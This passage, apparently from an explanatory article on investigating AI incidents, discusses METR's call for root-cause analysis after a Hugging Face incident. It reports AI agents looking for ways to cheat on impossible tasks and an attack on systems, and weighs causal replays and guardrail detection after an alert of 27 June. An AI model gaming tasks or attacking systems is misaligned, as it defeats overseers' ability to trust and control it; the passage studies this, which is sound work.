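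METR distinguishes between establishing the facts and finding the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

METR observes that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible by mistake, which suggests a possible cause. A causal replay could test whether the impossible tasks mattered by restoring agents to a point before they found the message board, giving some of them a solvable task, and comparing them with agents that kept the impossible one. METR mentions experiments, but its summary describes findings from messages and transcripts and doesn't report such a comparison. Anthropic's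 reruns of Mythos 5 come closer, since they continued a recorded run with a reminder about the model's limits added.

Replaying the Hugging Face incident would be much harder than replaying the teapot refund. Each agent responded to messages from hundreds of others, so one changed decision could alter what all of them did next. The stored messages would have the same limits as a customer's recorded replies. Investigators also couldn't restore Hugging Face's systems to their state in July, so they would have to simulate them in a closed network.

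What would have stopped the attack is easier to study from records. OpenAI's report states that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A company can check such a claim by passing the stored actions through the guardrails, much like a policy replay. But detection stops an unsafe action only if the system blocks it or someone responds, and the test was allowed to continue after the alert of 27 June.
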